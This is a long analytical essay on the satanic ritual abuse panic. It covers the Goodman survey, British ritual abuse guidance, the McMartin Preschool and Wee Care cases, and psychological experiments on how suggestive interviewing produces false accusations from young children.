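Deseret News reported that the respondents had described 12,264 accusations of ritual abuse and that investigators had not substantiated any of them. Writers have mistakenly repeated the figure ever since as a count of false satanic cases. The postcards also asked about religious abuse, such as beatings meant to drive out the devil, so the total probably includes many cases that had nothing to do with satanism. More than one person may have reported the same case. The researchers obtained details of only about 2,300 cases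 of all kinds, so they could not have checked 12,000.

Goodman and colleagues concluded that a very small group of clinicians accounted for most of the reports of ritual abuse. Most clinicians who had encountered any cases had encountered one or two. If about 54 respondents each reported more than 100, they supplied at least 5,400 of the 12,264 cases, or roughly 44%. One would expect this pattern if some therapists were producing the stories themselves. But the pattern alone does not show that the accusations were false, because a specialist might see many genuine victims through referrals from colleagues.

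Corroboration was poor even for the most extreme claims, which should have had the best evidence. These claims came from adults who said they had survived ritual abuse. Their cases included allegations of cannibalism (33%) and of babies bred for sacrifice (28%). When asked for evidence, clinicians cited drawings, fear of satanic symbols, scars of unknown origin or what a patient had said under hypnosis. One cited the 1986 Ritual Abuse Behavior Checklist, which includes many common childhood behaviours. Of 12 repressed-memory cases with supposed medical evidence, seven came from one clinician, who mentioned little more than scars.

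Even so, respondents overwhelmingly believed the accusations. In the part of the study on repressed memory, clinicians accepted the ritual elements more fully when a case had more bizarre features, but their acceptance was not related to the evidence for those elements. Summit had made a similar mistake in 1983 when he wrote that the most incredible accounts were the most likely to be true.

The survey did find some real cases. In a few, one or two people had used satanic themes while abusing children, and some of these cases included confessions or photographs. One prosecutor described grandparents accused of abusing five children. The grandparents had robes, candles and an inverted crucifix, and the children had a sexually transmitted infection. In another case, a man and a woman convicted of sexual abuse had taken two victims to a desert and frightened them with animal bones. The newspapers'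 claim that nobody had substantiated anything was therefore too broad. Phillip Shaver, one of the researchers, was more precise in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds No Proof of Child Abuse by Satanists*, saying they had found individual acts of extreme abuse with religious connections but no evidence that large satanic cults existed.

Among the agencies' cases, the conviction rate was almost as high for ritual abuse as for religious abuse. These convictions are weaker evidence of ritual abuse than they seem, because a jury can convict someone of sexual abuse without believing the claims about Satan, and because some juries in this period were wrong. The low response rates are another weakness, since people with a dramatic case may have been more likely to reply. The researchers had also deliberately included extra psychiatrists who specialised in dissociative disorders. Both factors would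 tend to inflate the number of accusations, but neither explains why the respondents, including those who believed in the cults, had so little evidence.

Goodman and colleagues also tested the common argument that children should be believed because they could not have invented such things. They asked children aged 3 to 16 about the devil, heaven, films and symbols. None of the children described satanic sexual abuse, so children probably do not make up the whole story unaided. But even some three-year-olds knew that the devil kills, and some older children mentioned animal sacrifice and drinking blood. An adult who already believed in the cult could supply the rest through questions.

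### What a theory of moral panic can explain

The sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) made the idea of a moral panic well known. It studied the reaction to fights between mods and rockers at English seaside towns in the 1960s. Newspapers exaggerated the fights and predicted more, and police and magistrates responded to the threat the newspapers described. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five marks of a panic: people become more concerned about some group, they grow hostile to it, many agree that the threat is serious, their alarm is out of proportion to the threat, and the panic rises and fades quickly.

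In *Intimate Enemies* (1992), Philip Jenkins argued that British campaigners and professionals with different aims, including feminists, evangelicals and social workers, had reinforced one another's fears about threats to children. Mary de Young linked the American day-care cases to unease about mothers who went out to work and left small children with strangers. That unease helps explain why accusations fell on nurseries, although most abuse happens at home.

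If a panic produced the accusations, they should follow training and publicity, resemble the material in circulation and fade once institutions lose interest. The history fits this pattern, but a real discovery could produce parts of it too. Reports of incest, which was real, also rose sharply after professionals learned to look for it. The evidence investigators find is a better test. In cases of ordinary sexual abuse, they found confessions, infections and photographs. American police searched for the satanic network for at least eight years and found no bodies, films of the ceremonies or organisation.

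Critics object that anyone who calls something a moral panic has already decided that the threat was exaggerated, and may then dismiss each new witness as part of the panic. *Organised child sexual abuse in the media* (2016) describes the moral panic account as only "the most common narrative". The objection has some force, because nobody can judge a reaction to be out of proportion without an estimate of the real threat. Lanning's murder figures and the survey provide a good enough estimate for the satanic network, but nobody has a reliable one for small groups who abuse children and use rituals to frighten them, and the theory can't provide it. The label also doesn't imply that nothing happened, since the mods and rockers did fight.

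In *The role of ritual in the organised abuse of children*, the criminologist Michael Salter takes such groups seriously. He interviewed 16 adults who reported ritual abuse in childhood, and he pointed to recent substantiated cases. A survivor he interviewed for other work said that Satan was "very handy for terrifying small children". On this view, ritual is mainly a way for abusers to control children, and nobody involved has to believe in the devil. This is much more plausible than a religious conspiracy, and it fits the few well-supported cases in the American survey. Interviews with 16 people can suggest how such abuse might work, but they can't show how common it is or whether all 16 memories are accurate.

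### Returns since 2000

Belief in organised satanic abuse has resurfaced several times. Investigators for Utah's attorney general reported in 1995 that they had found no evidence of organised satanic groups, but in 2022 the sheriff of Utah County announced an inquiry into "ritualistic" child sexual abuse going back decades. The county's elected prosecutor, who was running for re-election, said he had been accused in an old statement and denied the accusation. State legislators have since debated bills to create an offence of ritual abuse. Lanning had opposed such laws in 1992, partly because proof of a religious motive could help a defendant plead insanity.

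In Switzerland, a television documentary in 2021 led to official investigations of psychiatric clinics where staff had treated patients as victims of satanic cults and mind control. In Germany, *Der Spiegel* published a similar investigation of therapists in 2023, and the Catholic diocese of Münster closed its advice centre for organised and ritual violence that year. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory that began with anonymous internet posts in 2017, believe that a satanic elite abuses and kills children. The story is now familiar enough to spread among them without therapists or lists of symptoms.

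Current British claims are more modest. In July 2025, NAPAC, a charity for adult survivors, and the National Police Chiefs' Council published a review by the psychologist Elly Hanson and a briefing for police. According to NAPAC's *New Report and Guidance on Organised Ritual Abuse*, such cases are "not common, but neither are they vanishingly rare", and conspiracy stories have helped to keep the real ones hidden. The police definition requires a group that uses rituals as a form of torture to control and silence its victims, whether or not the abusers believe in anything supernatural.

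Hanson counts at least 14 British cases in which courts convicted people of child sexual abuse with widely acknowledged ritual elements. The most recent one that Hanson and Brown mention in *Shining a light on Organised Ritual Abuse* (2026) led to seven convictions in Glasgow. These cases are good evidence against the claim that ritual abuse never happens. But only nine of the 14 involved more than one abuser, according to CameraForensics' *The reality of organised ritual abuse* (2025), so the other five do not meet the police definition. One of the 14 is the Nottingham case, and people still dispute how much ritual it involved. An earlier British study by the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine found rituals in only a handful of the cases she examined.

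Hanson and Brown call the convictions the tip of a large iceberg. Their evidence is mostly what survivors have told therapists, helplines and researchers. They cite a 2013 survey of more than 100 clinical psychologists, in which 38% had dealt with at least one satanic or ritual case and most found the majority of such reports credible. Goodman and colleagues had found the same confidence in America, but very little evidence to justify it. Hanson and Brown reply that disbelief hides the evidence, because victims leave out the rituals and prosecutors drop them from the charges. That probably happens, and Lanning recommended something similar to investigators, but it doesn't show how many cases there are beyond the convictions.

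The way British agencies classify these cases could produce another misleading total. The definition quoted in the National FGM Centre's *Understanding Witchcraft, Spirit Possession & Ritualistic Abuse* (2025) groups ritual abuse with abuse by people who believe a child is a witch or possessed. A briefing on nine case reviews, announced in ESCB's *Witchcraft, spirit possession and ritualistic abuse (WSPRA) in serious case reviews* (2026), uses the same combined category. Abuse during exorcisms is well documented, and Goodman and colleagues found much better evidence for it than for satanic cults. If police record more cases under the combined heading, the increase will not show that organised ritual abuse is common unless someone counts the two kinds of abuse separately.

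The new guidance also asks police to stop assuming that such reports are untrue, Gibbons reports in *Police urged to shed ‘institutionalised disbelief’ in cases of witchcraft*. Hanson and Brown want practitioners to adopt "open, informed belief" and learn the subtle signs of ritual abuse. NAPAC adds that professionals must also investigate promptly to prevent injustice. Police should investigate a child's account however strange it sounds, but training in subtle signs is riskier because nobody has shown how often those signs appear in children who have not been ritually abused.

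## The McMartin Preschool case and the experiments on its interviews

The McMartin Preschool, a family-run nursery in Manhattan Beach, a prosperous seaside town near Los Angeles, was one of the first American nurseries where young children accused the staff of satanic abuse. Prosecutors charged seven people, pursued the case for seven years and convicted nobody. The therapists who questioned the children had recorded the interviews on video, so psychologists could later use the same methods to question other children about staged events. Nobody in Cleveland could say how often disclosure work led a child who had not been abused to say yes, but these experiments give some idea.

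### One complaint and a letter to parents

On 12 August 1983 a mother complained to the police that "Mr. Ray" had anally abused her son, who was two and a half. Ray Buckey, then 25, worked at the McMartin Preschool, which his grandmother had founded and his mother, Peggy McMartin Buckey, ran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *McMartin Verdict* (1990), medical examinations indicated that someone had sexually abused the boy. But Famous Trials, a law professor's website on well-known court cases, reports that the boy had attended the preschool only about ten times and could not identify Buckey from photographs. The police arrested Buckey on 7 September and released him while they continued to investigate.

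The next day the police chief and one of his captains, Kuhlmeyer and Wehner (1983), wrote to about 200 parents of current and former pupils. They named Buckey and asked parents to question their children. They listed the sexual acts he might have committed, said he might have photographed children naked, and asked if any child had seen him tie someone up. They also asked parents to keep the matter confidential and stressed that no other employee was under investigation.

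The police had good reason to ask, since other children might have been in danger and the boy was too young to tell them much. But the letter made every later answer harder to interpret. At a hearing, an eight-year-old girl said that a teacher had raped her, photographed her, tied her up and put her in a dark closet. The photographs and the tying up were both in the letter. The match would have been strong corroboration if she had known nothing about what the police suspected. Once parents had read the list and questioned their children about it, a true account could look the same as one shaped by the questioning.

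The investigation soon stopped being confidential. One mother learned of the letter on 9 September. Four days later she discussed with Peggy McMartin Buckey what would happen if her daughter had to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Another mother, whose testimony Famous Trials reproduces, heard about the letter from a friend and thought it "a definite possibility" that Buckey had touched children. She and her family asked her children, who all said no.

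The mother who made the first complaint later made much stranger ones. She said that Peggy McMartin Buckey had taken her son to a church, where he saw someone behead a baby and had to drink the blood. Most prosecutors eventually concluded that she was delusional. Her illness does not prove that her first complaint was false, but the jury never heard from the boy. His father refused to let him testify, and the judge ruled that the trial might be too stressful for him.

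### From one child to nearly four hundred

Parents demanded a full investigation, and the district attorney's office handed much of it to Children's Institute International, a Los Angeles centre that diagnosed and treated abused children. Kee MacFarlane, a consultant, conducted many of the interviews with little previous experience of such work, and the centre brought in untrained therapists to assist. Famous Trials says that the centre interviewed 400 children and had diagnosed 384 of them as sexually abused by March 1984. The Los Angeles Times says only that most of the families who went there were told that their children were victims.

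If the higher figures are right, the interviewers found abuse in 96% of the children. Suppose that 360 of the 400 had been abused, an extraordinary number for one nursery. The interviewers cleared only 16 children, so they must have wrongly found abuse in at least 24 of the 40 who had not been abused, a false-positive rate of at least 60%. If fewer children had been abused, the rate would have been higher.

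Most of the children at first denied that anything had happened. MacFarlane later testified that they had kept silent because of a "denial syndrome", or because they feared that they or their families would be killed if they told. Others had drawn the same reasoning from Summit's accommodation syndrome. According to *Controlling for Confirmation Bias in Child Sexual Abuse Interviews*, a similar belief led interviewers of the period to ask repeated, leading questions.

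Medical examinations seemed to confirm the interviews. Astrid Heger, the centre's doctor, concluded that 80% of the children she examined had been molested. But she relied mainly on the children's histories, which came largely from the interviews, so the examinations were not an independent check. She believed that a medical conclusion "should validate the child's history". Her first examinations found physical evidence in only six cases. She then used a magnifying instrument to look for tiny scars, which other researchers later said were common in children who had not been abused. At the trial, a defence expert considered nine of the eleven alleged victims "perfectly normal", though, as in Cleveland, a normal examination could not rule out abuse.

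The allegations grew as the investigation continued. Children described a secret room reached by a tunnel, abuse in car washes and on farms, and animal sacrifices in a church. One boy said that teachers had made the class dig up coffins in a cemetery. A ten-year-old identified the city attorney, a film star, a priest and four nuns as abusers. Investigators began looking into eight other nurseries and dozens of people they had not charged.

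Many of these stories, if true, should have left evidence. The police found none of the nude photographs that children had described. In March 1985 parents used an earthmover to dig up the lot next to the nursery, where children said that staff had buried animals. The parents told the Los Angeles Times that they had acted because the authorities had not responded (*McMartin Parents Spur Action by Authorities*). The sheriff's crime laboratory took over, and the district attorney hired archaeologists, but nobody found a secret room.

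The children's claims about rooms gave investigators a rare chance to check the interviewers' results, because they could look for a room but could not establish whether a teacher had touched a child in private years earlier. Since the interviews had led to false claims about places and objects, the claims about abuse needed better support than another interview of the same kind. Some abusers do put on frightening performances for children, so a strange detail does not prove that a child is wrong about everything else, though a performance could not explain a memory of a room that did not exist.

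### Seven defendants, two trials and no convictions

The district attorney, Robert Philibosian, was running for re-election, and Time's *Six Years of Trial by Torture* reports that his campaign was going badly when he took up the case. In March 1984, six months after the police had told parents that no employee other than Buckey was under investigation, a grand jury indicted Buckey, his mother, his sister, his grandmother and three other teachers. Television crews went with the police to film the arrests, and officers arrested Buckey's sister in front of her high school class.

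The case then shrank at almost every stage.

| Date | Stage | Defendants | Charges | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Grand jury indictment | 7 | 115 | 18 testified |
| May 1984 | Prosecutors' new complaint | 7 | 208 | 41 alleged victims |
| January 1986 | End of preliminary hearing | 7 | 135 | 14 testified |
| March 1988 | First trial, during testimony | 2 | 100 | 14 alleged victims |
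| January 1990 | First trial, verdicts | 2 | 65 | 11 alleged victims, 9 of whom testified |
| July 1990 | Second trial | 1 | 8 | 3 alleged victims |

The preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides if there is enough evidence for a trial, lasted 18 months. Lawyers questioned one child for 16 days. The judge sent all seven defendants to trial, but eight days later the new district attorney, Ira Reiner, dropped the charges against five of them because the evidence was "incredibly weak".

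Glenn Stevens, one of the original prosecutors, had also lost confidence in the case. He told film-makers that the children had kept "embellishing and embellishing" their stories, and that prosecutors had withheld information from the defence about the first mother's mental state. Stevens's film contract gave him a reason to tell a dramatic story, but his admission about the withheld information was still important because the jury would need to know how reliable the first accuser was.

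The trial of Buckey and his mother opened in July 1987. Nine children testified and, apart from minor inconsistencies, kept to their earlier accounts. Prosecutors also called a cellmate who said Buckey had confessed to him, but the cellmate had nine felony convictions and had admitted to perjury. In January 1990, after nine weeks of deliberation, the jury acquitted the defendants on 52 charges, 40 against Buckey and 12 against his mother. It could not agree on the other 13.

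According to the Los Angeles Times, most of the jurors believed that the child witnesses had been abused, but thought prosecutors had not shown that the Buckeys were responsible. The foreman said that the interview tapes were "too biased, too leading", and another juror complained that the children never got the chance to describe events in their own words. The interviews had therefore helped to jail the defendants if they were innocent, and had helped an abuser escape conviction if someone at the nursery had abused children. The political scientist Ross Cheit has since argued that writers dismissed the evidence in cases like this too readily.

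Reiner retried Buckey on eight of the unresolved charges. The three alleged victims were now 11, 12 and 14, and were describing events from when they were between two and five. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), their testimony often contradicted what they had said at the first trial and in the taped interviews. The second jury also deadlocked, with most jurors favoring acquittal on all but one charge. The Los Angeles Times' *A Mistrial for Buckey* reported that the jury had agreed to acquit him on two charges, but then one juror changed sides. Prosecutors then dropped the case. Time's *The Longest Mistrial* remarked that nobody might ever know if the stories were true.

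By then Buckey had spent five years in jail and his mother nearly two. Estimates of the cost range from $13 million for the first trial alone to more than $15 million for the whole case.

The former pupils have since given conflicting accounts. After the first verdict, a 15-year-old who had testified insisted that the children had told the truth. In 2005 another former pupil said he had lied. According to History News Network's *McMartin Pre-Schooler*, he remembered only being happy at the nursery and had been desperate to please his stepfather, a Manhattan Beach police officer. His retraction does not establish what happened to the other children, but his explanation fits psychologists' later findings on why children give the answers adults want.

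### How the interviewers asked their questions

*The nature of children's true and false narratives* (Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke, 2002), a review of research on children's accounts, uses the term "interviewer bias" when an interviewer already believes something happened and looks only for confirmation. A biased interviewer challenges a child who says no and accepts a yes without question, however odd the details. Interviewers can convey their belief to the child through several techniques. The examples below come from the McMartin tapes and from experiments that used similar methods.

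A **suggestive question** contains information that the child has not given. In one experiment, the interviewer asked, "Was Sam Stone happy or sad that he got that bear dirty?" Stone had not touched the bear, but a child who answers either "happy" or "sad" has accepted that he did. Even a plain yes-or-no question is risky with small children, who tend to say yes and rarely say they don't know.

**Reports of what other children said** put pressure on a child to conform. One McMartin therapist told a child that 183 other children had already revealed "yucky secrets". She also said the teachers were "sick in the head" and deserved a beating, which taught the child to see them as bad people.

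**Praise and criticism** show a child which answers the adult wants. In one experiment, children heard "Great" when they agreed with a false suggestion and "You're not doing well" when they did not. Michael Maloney, a defence expert at the McMartin trial, said the interviewers had encouraged children to please their parents and prove they were "good detectives".

**Repeated questions** can have the same effect without open criticism. A child who says no and hears the question again may assume that "no" was wrong. In an experiment based on the McMartin interviews, the interviewer told the child outright that the answer was wrong and asked again.

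In an **invitation to speculate**, the interviewer asks the child to imagine something instead of remembering it. Bruck and colleagues give the example of asking how a child would have felt "if you did remember it happening to you". Young children can later mistake what they imagined for a memory. MacFarlane's puppets, including Mr. Alligator and Detective Dog, may have blurred the difference further by making the interview feel like a game.

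*Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (Schreiber, Bellah and colleagues, 2006) tested how unusual these methods were by comparing 54 interview transcripts from McMartin, the Wee Care nursery in New Jersey, where Michaels taught, and an ordinary child protection service. Interviewers in one or both of the nursery cases were significantly more likely than the child protection interviewers to introduce suggestive information, praise or make promises, express disbelief or disapproval, press children to conform, and invite them to pretend or speculate. The comparison confirms that critics had not simply picked the worst moments from otherwise normal interviews.

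### Copying the interviews in a classroom

A transcript can show that an interviewer pressed a child but not whether the child's answer was false, so researchers needed an event they had seen themselves. For *More than suggestion* (1998), Garven, Wood and colleagues sent a visitor to a nursery class and had the children interviewed a week later about things he had not done. Thirty children heard only suggestive questions. With the other 36, the interviewer also used techniques from the McMartin transcripts, including praise, criticism, claims about what other children had said and invitations to speculate.

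Children in the first group wrongly accused the visitor in 17% of their answers, compared with 58% in the McMartin group. Most of the false accusations in the McMartin group came from the pressure in the interviewer's responses to the children, rather than from the suggestive questions alone.

These figures can serve as rough false-positive rates. If half the children in an investigation have been abused and all of those children say yes when asked, a false-positive rate of 17% means that a child who says yes has an 85% chance of having been abused. At 58%, the chance falls to 63%, so an interviewer who began with even odds would learn very little from the answer. Because the experiment counted answers rather than children, an interviewer who asks many questions and treats a single yes as a disclosure could wrongly identify a much larger share of the children as abused.

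In a second experiment, reported in *Allegations of wrongdoing*, Garven, Wood and Malpass (2000) tried to find out which techniques were responsible. They interviewed 120 children aged five to seven about another classroom visitor and focused on two techniques: reinforcement (praise and criticism) and telling children what other children had said.

| Type of claim | False allegations with reinforcement | False allegations without it |
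|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrongdoing by the visitor | 35% | 12% |
| Fantastic events, such as leaving school in a helicopter | 52% | 5% |

Reinforcement roughly tripled the false claims of ordinary wrongdoing and increased the fantastic ones tenfold. Without it, the children made fewer fantastic claims than ordinary ones, presumably because they knew they had not, for example, been in a helicopter. Children at McMartin could therefore have described impossible events without being unusually imaginative or disturbed. They may have agreed to some of these stories without believing them, but the experiment does not show how many did.

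Telling children what others had said did not by itself make their answers less accurate. It might still reduce accuracy when combined with other pressures, or when a child hears that 183 others have already told.

In a second interview, the children repeated their false claims even though the reinforcement had stopped. A careful interviewer who sees a child after a bad interview may therefore hear the same false account, and nothing in the later interview would explain it. The result also weakens one of the prosecution's better arguments at the McMartin trial, that the children kept to their stories for years.

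### Sam Stone and the effect of a bad reputation

The Garven experiments used only one or two interviews with each child. Real investigations can last for months, and children may already have heard that the suspect is a bad person. *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995) describes a Texas case in which a mother had often told her daughter that a man was bad. After many suggestive interviews, the girl's testimony helped put him on death row. She later swore that she had claimed to be certain because she wanted to help the adults, and he eventually went free.

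To separate the effects of reputation and suggestion, Leichtman and Ceci studied 176 children aged three to six. A stranger called Sam Stone visited their day-care centres, said hello, commented on a story, walked around the room and left after two minutes without damaging anything.

The researchers divided the children into four groups. One group heard nothing about Stone before his visit and had four neutral interviews after it. A second group had the same interviews, but before the visit heard 12 stories in which Stone was kind but clumsy and kept breaking things. A third group heard no stories, but the interviewer's questions in all four interviews implied that Stone had torn a book and dirtied a teddy bear. The fourth group had both the stories and the suggestive questions. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child to describe it, then asked directly about the book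 and the bear.

The results for the three- and four-year-olds were as follows.

| What the children had heard | Accused Stone without prompting | Accused him when asked directly | Said they had seen it | Still said so after a gentle challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral interviews only | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stories about his clumsiness | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Suggestive interviews | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
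| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages in the first column are of children, while most of those in the other columns are of answers. Five- and six-year-olds made fewer errors, but 30% of those who had heard both the stories and the suggestions still accused Stone without prompting.

The stories alone did not lead children to make spontaneous accusations, but they did make children more likely to agree when someone asked. The suggestions had a stronger effect, and combining them with the stories had the strongest. At McMartin, therapists called the teachers sick and asked leading questions in the same interviews.

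The last column is more encouraging, because many children gave up the claim when the interviewer asked if they had really seen it happen. A sceptical question of this kind might have exposed some false accusations early at McMartin, but the interviewers there were sceptical mostly of denials.

Leichtman and Ceci assigned whole classrooms to the groups to stop classmates from comparing their experiences. With only eight classrooms, an unusual teacher or one talkative child could have influenced a group's results. Such effects are unlikely to explain all of the large difference between the neutral interviews and the combined condition, but the exact percentages are less certain than a sample of 176 children might suggest.

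The false accounts were also convincing. Leichtman and Ceci showed videos of three of the children to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. The viewers rated a girl who had described the visit accurately as the least credible, and the girl who had made the most false claims and supplied the most detail as the most credible. More than 1,500 other professionals later did no better than chance on the same videos. Three children, chosen because their answers differed, are too few to show how often professionals are fooled, but the result is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be able to tell true accounts from false ones.

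Bruck and colleagues repeatedly interviewed preschool children about real and fictitious events, using suggestive techniques, and analyzed the children's words instead of relying on viewers' impressions. The false stories contained more spontaneous details than the true ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They also contained more elaboration and aggression, and changed more from one telling to the next. A court that heard only the last telling would miss the changes and might take the detail as a sign of truth.

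### Lyon's case against the experiments

Lyon was the strongest critic of this research, and his work on children's denials also challenged the psychologists' view. In *The New Wave in Children's Suggestibility Research*, Lyon (1999) accepted that the experiments were highly informative, but objected that the researchers assumed, with little evidence, that highly suggestive interviews were normal in abuse investigations. If most interviewers ask a few clumsy questions and stop, a 58% error rate is almost no guide to the average case.

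The transcript comparison mostly supports him. Interviewers at the ordinary child protection service used the suggestive techniques much less than interviewers in the nursery cases did. Wood and Garven, two of the researchers behind the McMartin experiments, reached a similar view in *How Sexual Abuse Interviews Go Astray* (2000). They distinguished improper interviewing, which can produce false allegations, from clumsy interviewing, which usually does not but can harm real victims in other ways. They thought clumsy interviewing was more common.

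However, Schreiber and colleagues had ordinary interviews from only one service, and transcripts record only the official conversation. Leichtman and Ceci cite estimates that a child who reaches court has had between 4 and 11 forensic interviews on average, besides questions from parents and therapists. In a Minnesota case in the 1980s, a mother said that investigators had interviewed her daughter at least 30 times. A child may give a contaminated account even in a good interview because of what someone asked at home, and the police had invited McMartin parents by letter to question their children.

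*Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* (Denne, Sullivan and Neal, 2026) examined all 339 known exonerations for child sexual abuse in the United States. The researchers found suggestive questioning in 21.8% of the cases and allegations of satanic ritual abuse in 15%, and both became less common over time. They worked from summaries about a page long and counted suggestive questioning only if the summary mentioned it, so the true share may be higher. But if the figure is roughly right, most of these wrongful convictions had some other cause, and better interviewing alone would not have prevented them.

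Lyon also argued that laboratory experiments leave out the reasons children keep quiet about abuse. A child has no reason to protect Sam Stone or feel embarrassed, whereas an abused child may love the abuser, fear him or be ashamed. If children are reluctant to describe real abuse, they should be harder to persuade to describe abuse that never happened. Lyon cited early studies by Gail Goodman, who later helped lead the American survey of ritual abuse claims. In those studies, children as young as four rejected suggestions of abusive behaviour nearly every time. Goodman acknowledged that she had not reproduced the repeated interviews, or the suggestions about a suspect's character, that occur in real cases.

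Later experiments support a weaker version of Lyon's argument, in which embarrassment seems to make false claims less likely but does not rule them out. In a study by Pezdek and Hodge, many children agreed after two suggestive interviews that they had once been lost, but few agreed that they had been given an enema. In other studies that Bruck and colleagues review, however, preschool children falsely said that a doctor had put a finger or a stick into their genitals, or that a man had removed some of their friends' clothes.

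Villarquide, Cea and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Meta-analytic review of the effects of suggestion on children's memory*, which covers 17 experiments with children under 12. Suggestion had an effect of 1.31 standard deviations on children who had taken part in an event and 2.00 on those who had only an indirect role in it. Both effects are very large. Across all the studies, the researchers estimated a 31.3% chance that a child would take in suggested information. This figure combines mild and severe methods, and the review included only immediate effects, so it cannot show what months of questioning would do.

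Lyon's point about loyalty also applies more to a father than to a nursery teacher whom a child has not seen for several years. The McMartin children had less reason to protect the people they accused, and their parents already suspected abuse, so an accusation could be the easier answer for the children.

Many children are reluctant to talk about abuse. *A meta analysis of the prevalence of child sexual abuse disclosure* (2019) combined 45 samples, totalling 31,225 participants, and found that 64.1% disclosed abuse in a forensic interview. Boys, younger children and those who had not already told someone were the least likely to disclose. Some of the children who did not disclose may not have been abused, since investigators can be mistaken about which children are victims. Interviewing preschoolers is especially difficult because they are both the most suggestible and among the most likely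 to say nothing.

Lyon's last objection was that the researchers' neutral scientific tone concealed a choice about which error matters more. Suppose an interviewer sees 200 children, half of them abused, and neutral interviews bring out 64 of the 100 true accounts and 5 false ones. Suppose also that pressure raises the number of true accounts to 90. If it also raises the false-positive rate to 58%, as in the McMartin experiment, the interviewer will get 26 more true accounts and 53 more false ones. If Lyon is right that children resist false claims of abuse, and the rate is only 20%, there will be 15 more false accounts. Some people would accept that to protect 26 more children.

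However, the case for pressure depends on the figure of 90, which is invented. Bruck and colleagues pointed out that researchers had documented the risks of suggestive interviewing but not its benefits. Pressure would also make the 64 children who would have told the truth without it harder to believe, because the interviewer would not know which accounts were false. In this example, 93% of the accounts from neutral interviews are true, compared with 61% or 82% of those obtained under pressure.

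An interviewer can also encourage a frightened child without rewarding particular answers. *Effects of interviewer support on children's memory and suggestibility* (2019), a review of 15 experiments, found that children resisted misleading questions better when the interviewer was warm regardless of what they said. Modern interview protocols try to combine this kind of support with open questions. However, the experiments measured accuracy and could not show how many abused children who had told no one else would speak to a kind interviewer.

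## Wee Care and Christchurch, and how courts judged children's testimony

Experiments can measure how often an interviewing method produces false accounts, but a court must judge one child's account without knowing what happened. Appeal judges in New Jersey and New Zealand each reviewed the convictions of a nursery worker in a case that depended almost entirely on what small children had said. The New Jersey judges focused on the investigators' questions. In New Zealand, the main problems were the questions parents had asked at home and a psychiatrist's testimony to the jury.

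### Kelly Michaels and the Wee Care nursery

In September 1984 the Wee Care Day Nursery in Maplewood, New Jersey, hired Kelly Michaels, a college senior. In her seven months there, no parent, child or colleague complained about her. On 26 April 1985 a mother took her four-year-old son to a paediatrician about a rash. While a nurse was taking his temperature rectally, the boy said, "this is what my teacher does to me at nap time at school." He said the teacher was Kelly, and when his mother questioned him, he added that she had done it to another boy.

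The remark was spontaneous and needed investigating, but it was ambiguous. The boy may have meant that Michaels took his temperature rectally, or only that she took it. His mother did not tell the doctor what he had said, so the doctor did not check for signs of abuse. Michaels answered investigators' questions for about nine hours and passed a lie detector test. The prosecutor's office and the state's child protection agency then interviewed dozens of other children, some repeatedly over nearly two years.

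The case grew from three charges in June 1985 to 163 at the start of the trial two years later. In April 1988 the jury convicted Michaels on 115 counts, and the judge sentenced her to 47 years in prison, with no parole for 14. She had served five years when a state appeal court, the Appellate Division, overturned the convictions in 1993. It found several major errors, one of which concerned the prosecution's expert, who had told the jury that the children's behaviour was consistent with sexual abuse. The court also ruled that prosecutors could retry Michaels only if they first satisfied a judge that the interviews had not ruined the children's evidence. The prosecutors appealed against that condition.

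The Supreme Court of New Jersey's judgment in *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994) includes a count of what interviewers did with the 34 children whose interview transcripts survived.

| What the interviewers did | Children, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Asked questions that stated or strongly suggested that sexual acts had happened | 29 |
| Asked questions that suggested nudity | 23 |
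| Said that other children had already reported "bad things" | 17 |
| Said that Michaels was in jail for doing bad things to children | 15 |

The 34 were only about half of the children the child protection agency interviewed. The agency did not start taping interviews until 19 June 1985, almost two months after the boy's remark, and investigators destroyed some of the notes from earlier interviews. Nobody can now check whether interviewers prompted the children more or less heavily at first. In the surviving transcripts, no child described sexual abuse in response to an open question.

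In an appendix, the judges summarised three of the interviews, which show how the children were questioned. In one, a three-year-old girl knew that Kelly was in jail for "bad things" but could not name any bad thing Kelly had done to her. When a detective asked what had made Kelly a bad girl, she answered that Kelly "readed". He then asked in turn whether Kelly had hurt her with a knife, a spoon, a fork and a wooden spoon, and she said no.

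In the Wee Care case, a boy of four and a half told two investigators "I hate you" at least ten times. When one of them asked if Kelly Michaels had hurt him with a fork, he said he had forgotten. They promised he could go if he told them what she had done, and when they asked again what she had used, he said, "The fork." The investigators had introduced the word, but a jury that heard only his last answer could not have known that. In the same interview, he also described acts that were physically impossible.

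A six-year-old boy insisted that he had not been hurt and had not seen anyone else hurt. The investigator questioning him about Michaels suggested that "maybe you fought her off". Agreeing would have turned the boy's denial into an account of an attempted assault. The investigator also offered him a visit to a jail cell and finally said he would have to tell the boy's friends that the boy didn't want to help them. The boy still refused to accuse Michaels.

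### The psychologists' brief and the ruling of 1994

While the case was before the Supreme Court, the psychologists Maggie Bruck and Stephen Ceci wrote a brief to inform the judges on behalf of social scientists who were not parties to the case. Bruck and Ceci reviewed the research on children's suggestibility, including their own experiments. They accepted that young children can give accurate accounts when adults question them neutrally, but argued that the Wee Care interviewers had used so many suggestive methods that the children's reports might simply reflect what the interviewers had put to them.

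It is hard to say how much the brief influenced the outcome. The judges did not cite it, and they had plenty of other material, including academic work on child witnesses and interview guidelines that an American prosecutors' institute had published in 1987. The guidelines told interviewers to stay neutral, avoid leading questions, and never threaten a child or repeat what other children had reported. The Wee Care investigators had gone against all of this advice, although most of the interviews took place two years before it was published. The judges attributed the investigators' conduct to poor training and excessive zeal rather than bad faith.

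All seven judges of the Supreme Court of New Jersey thought these interviews could have substantially distorted what the children remembered, and they upheld the requirement for a hearing, known as a taint hearing, before any retrial. The court declined to decide whether children in general are more suggestible than adults, which it called a "hotly debated topic".

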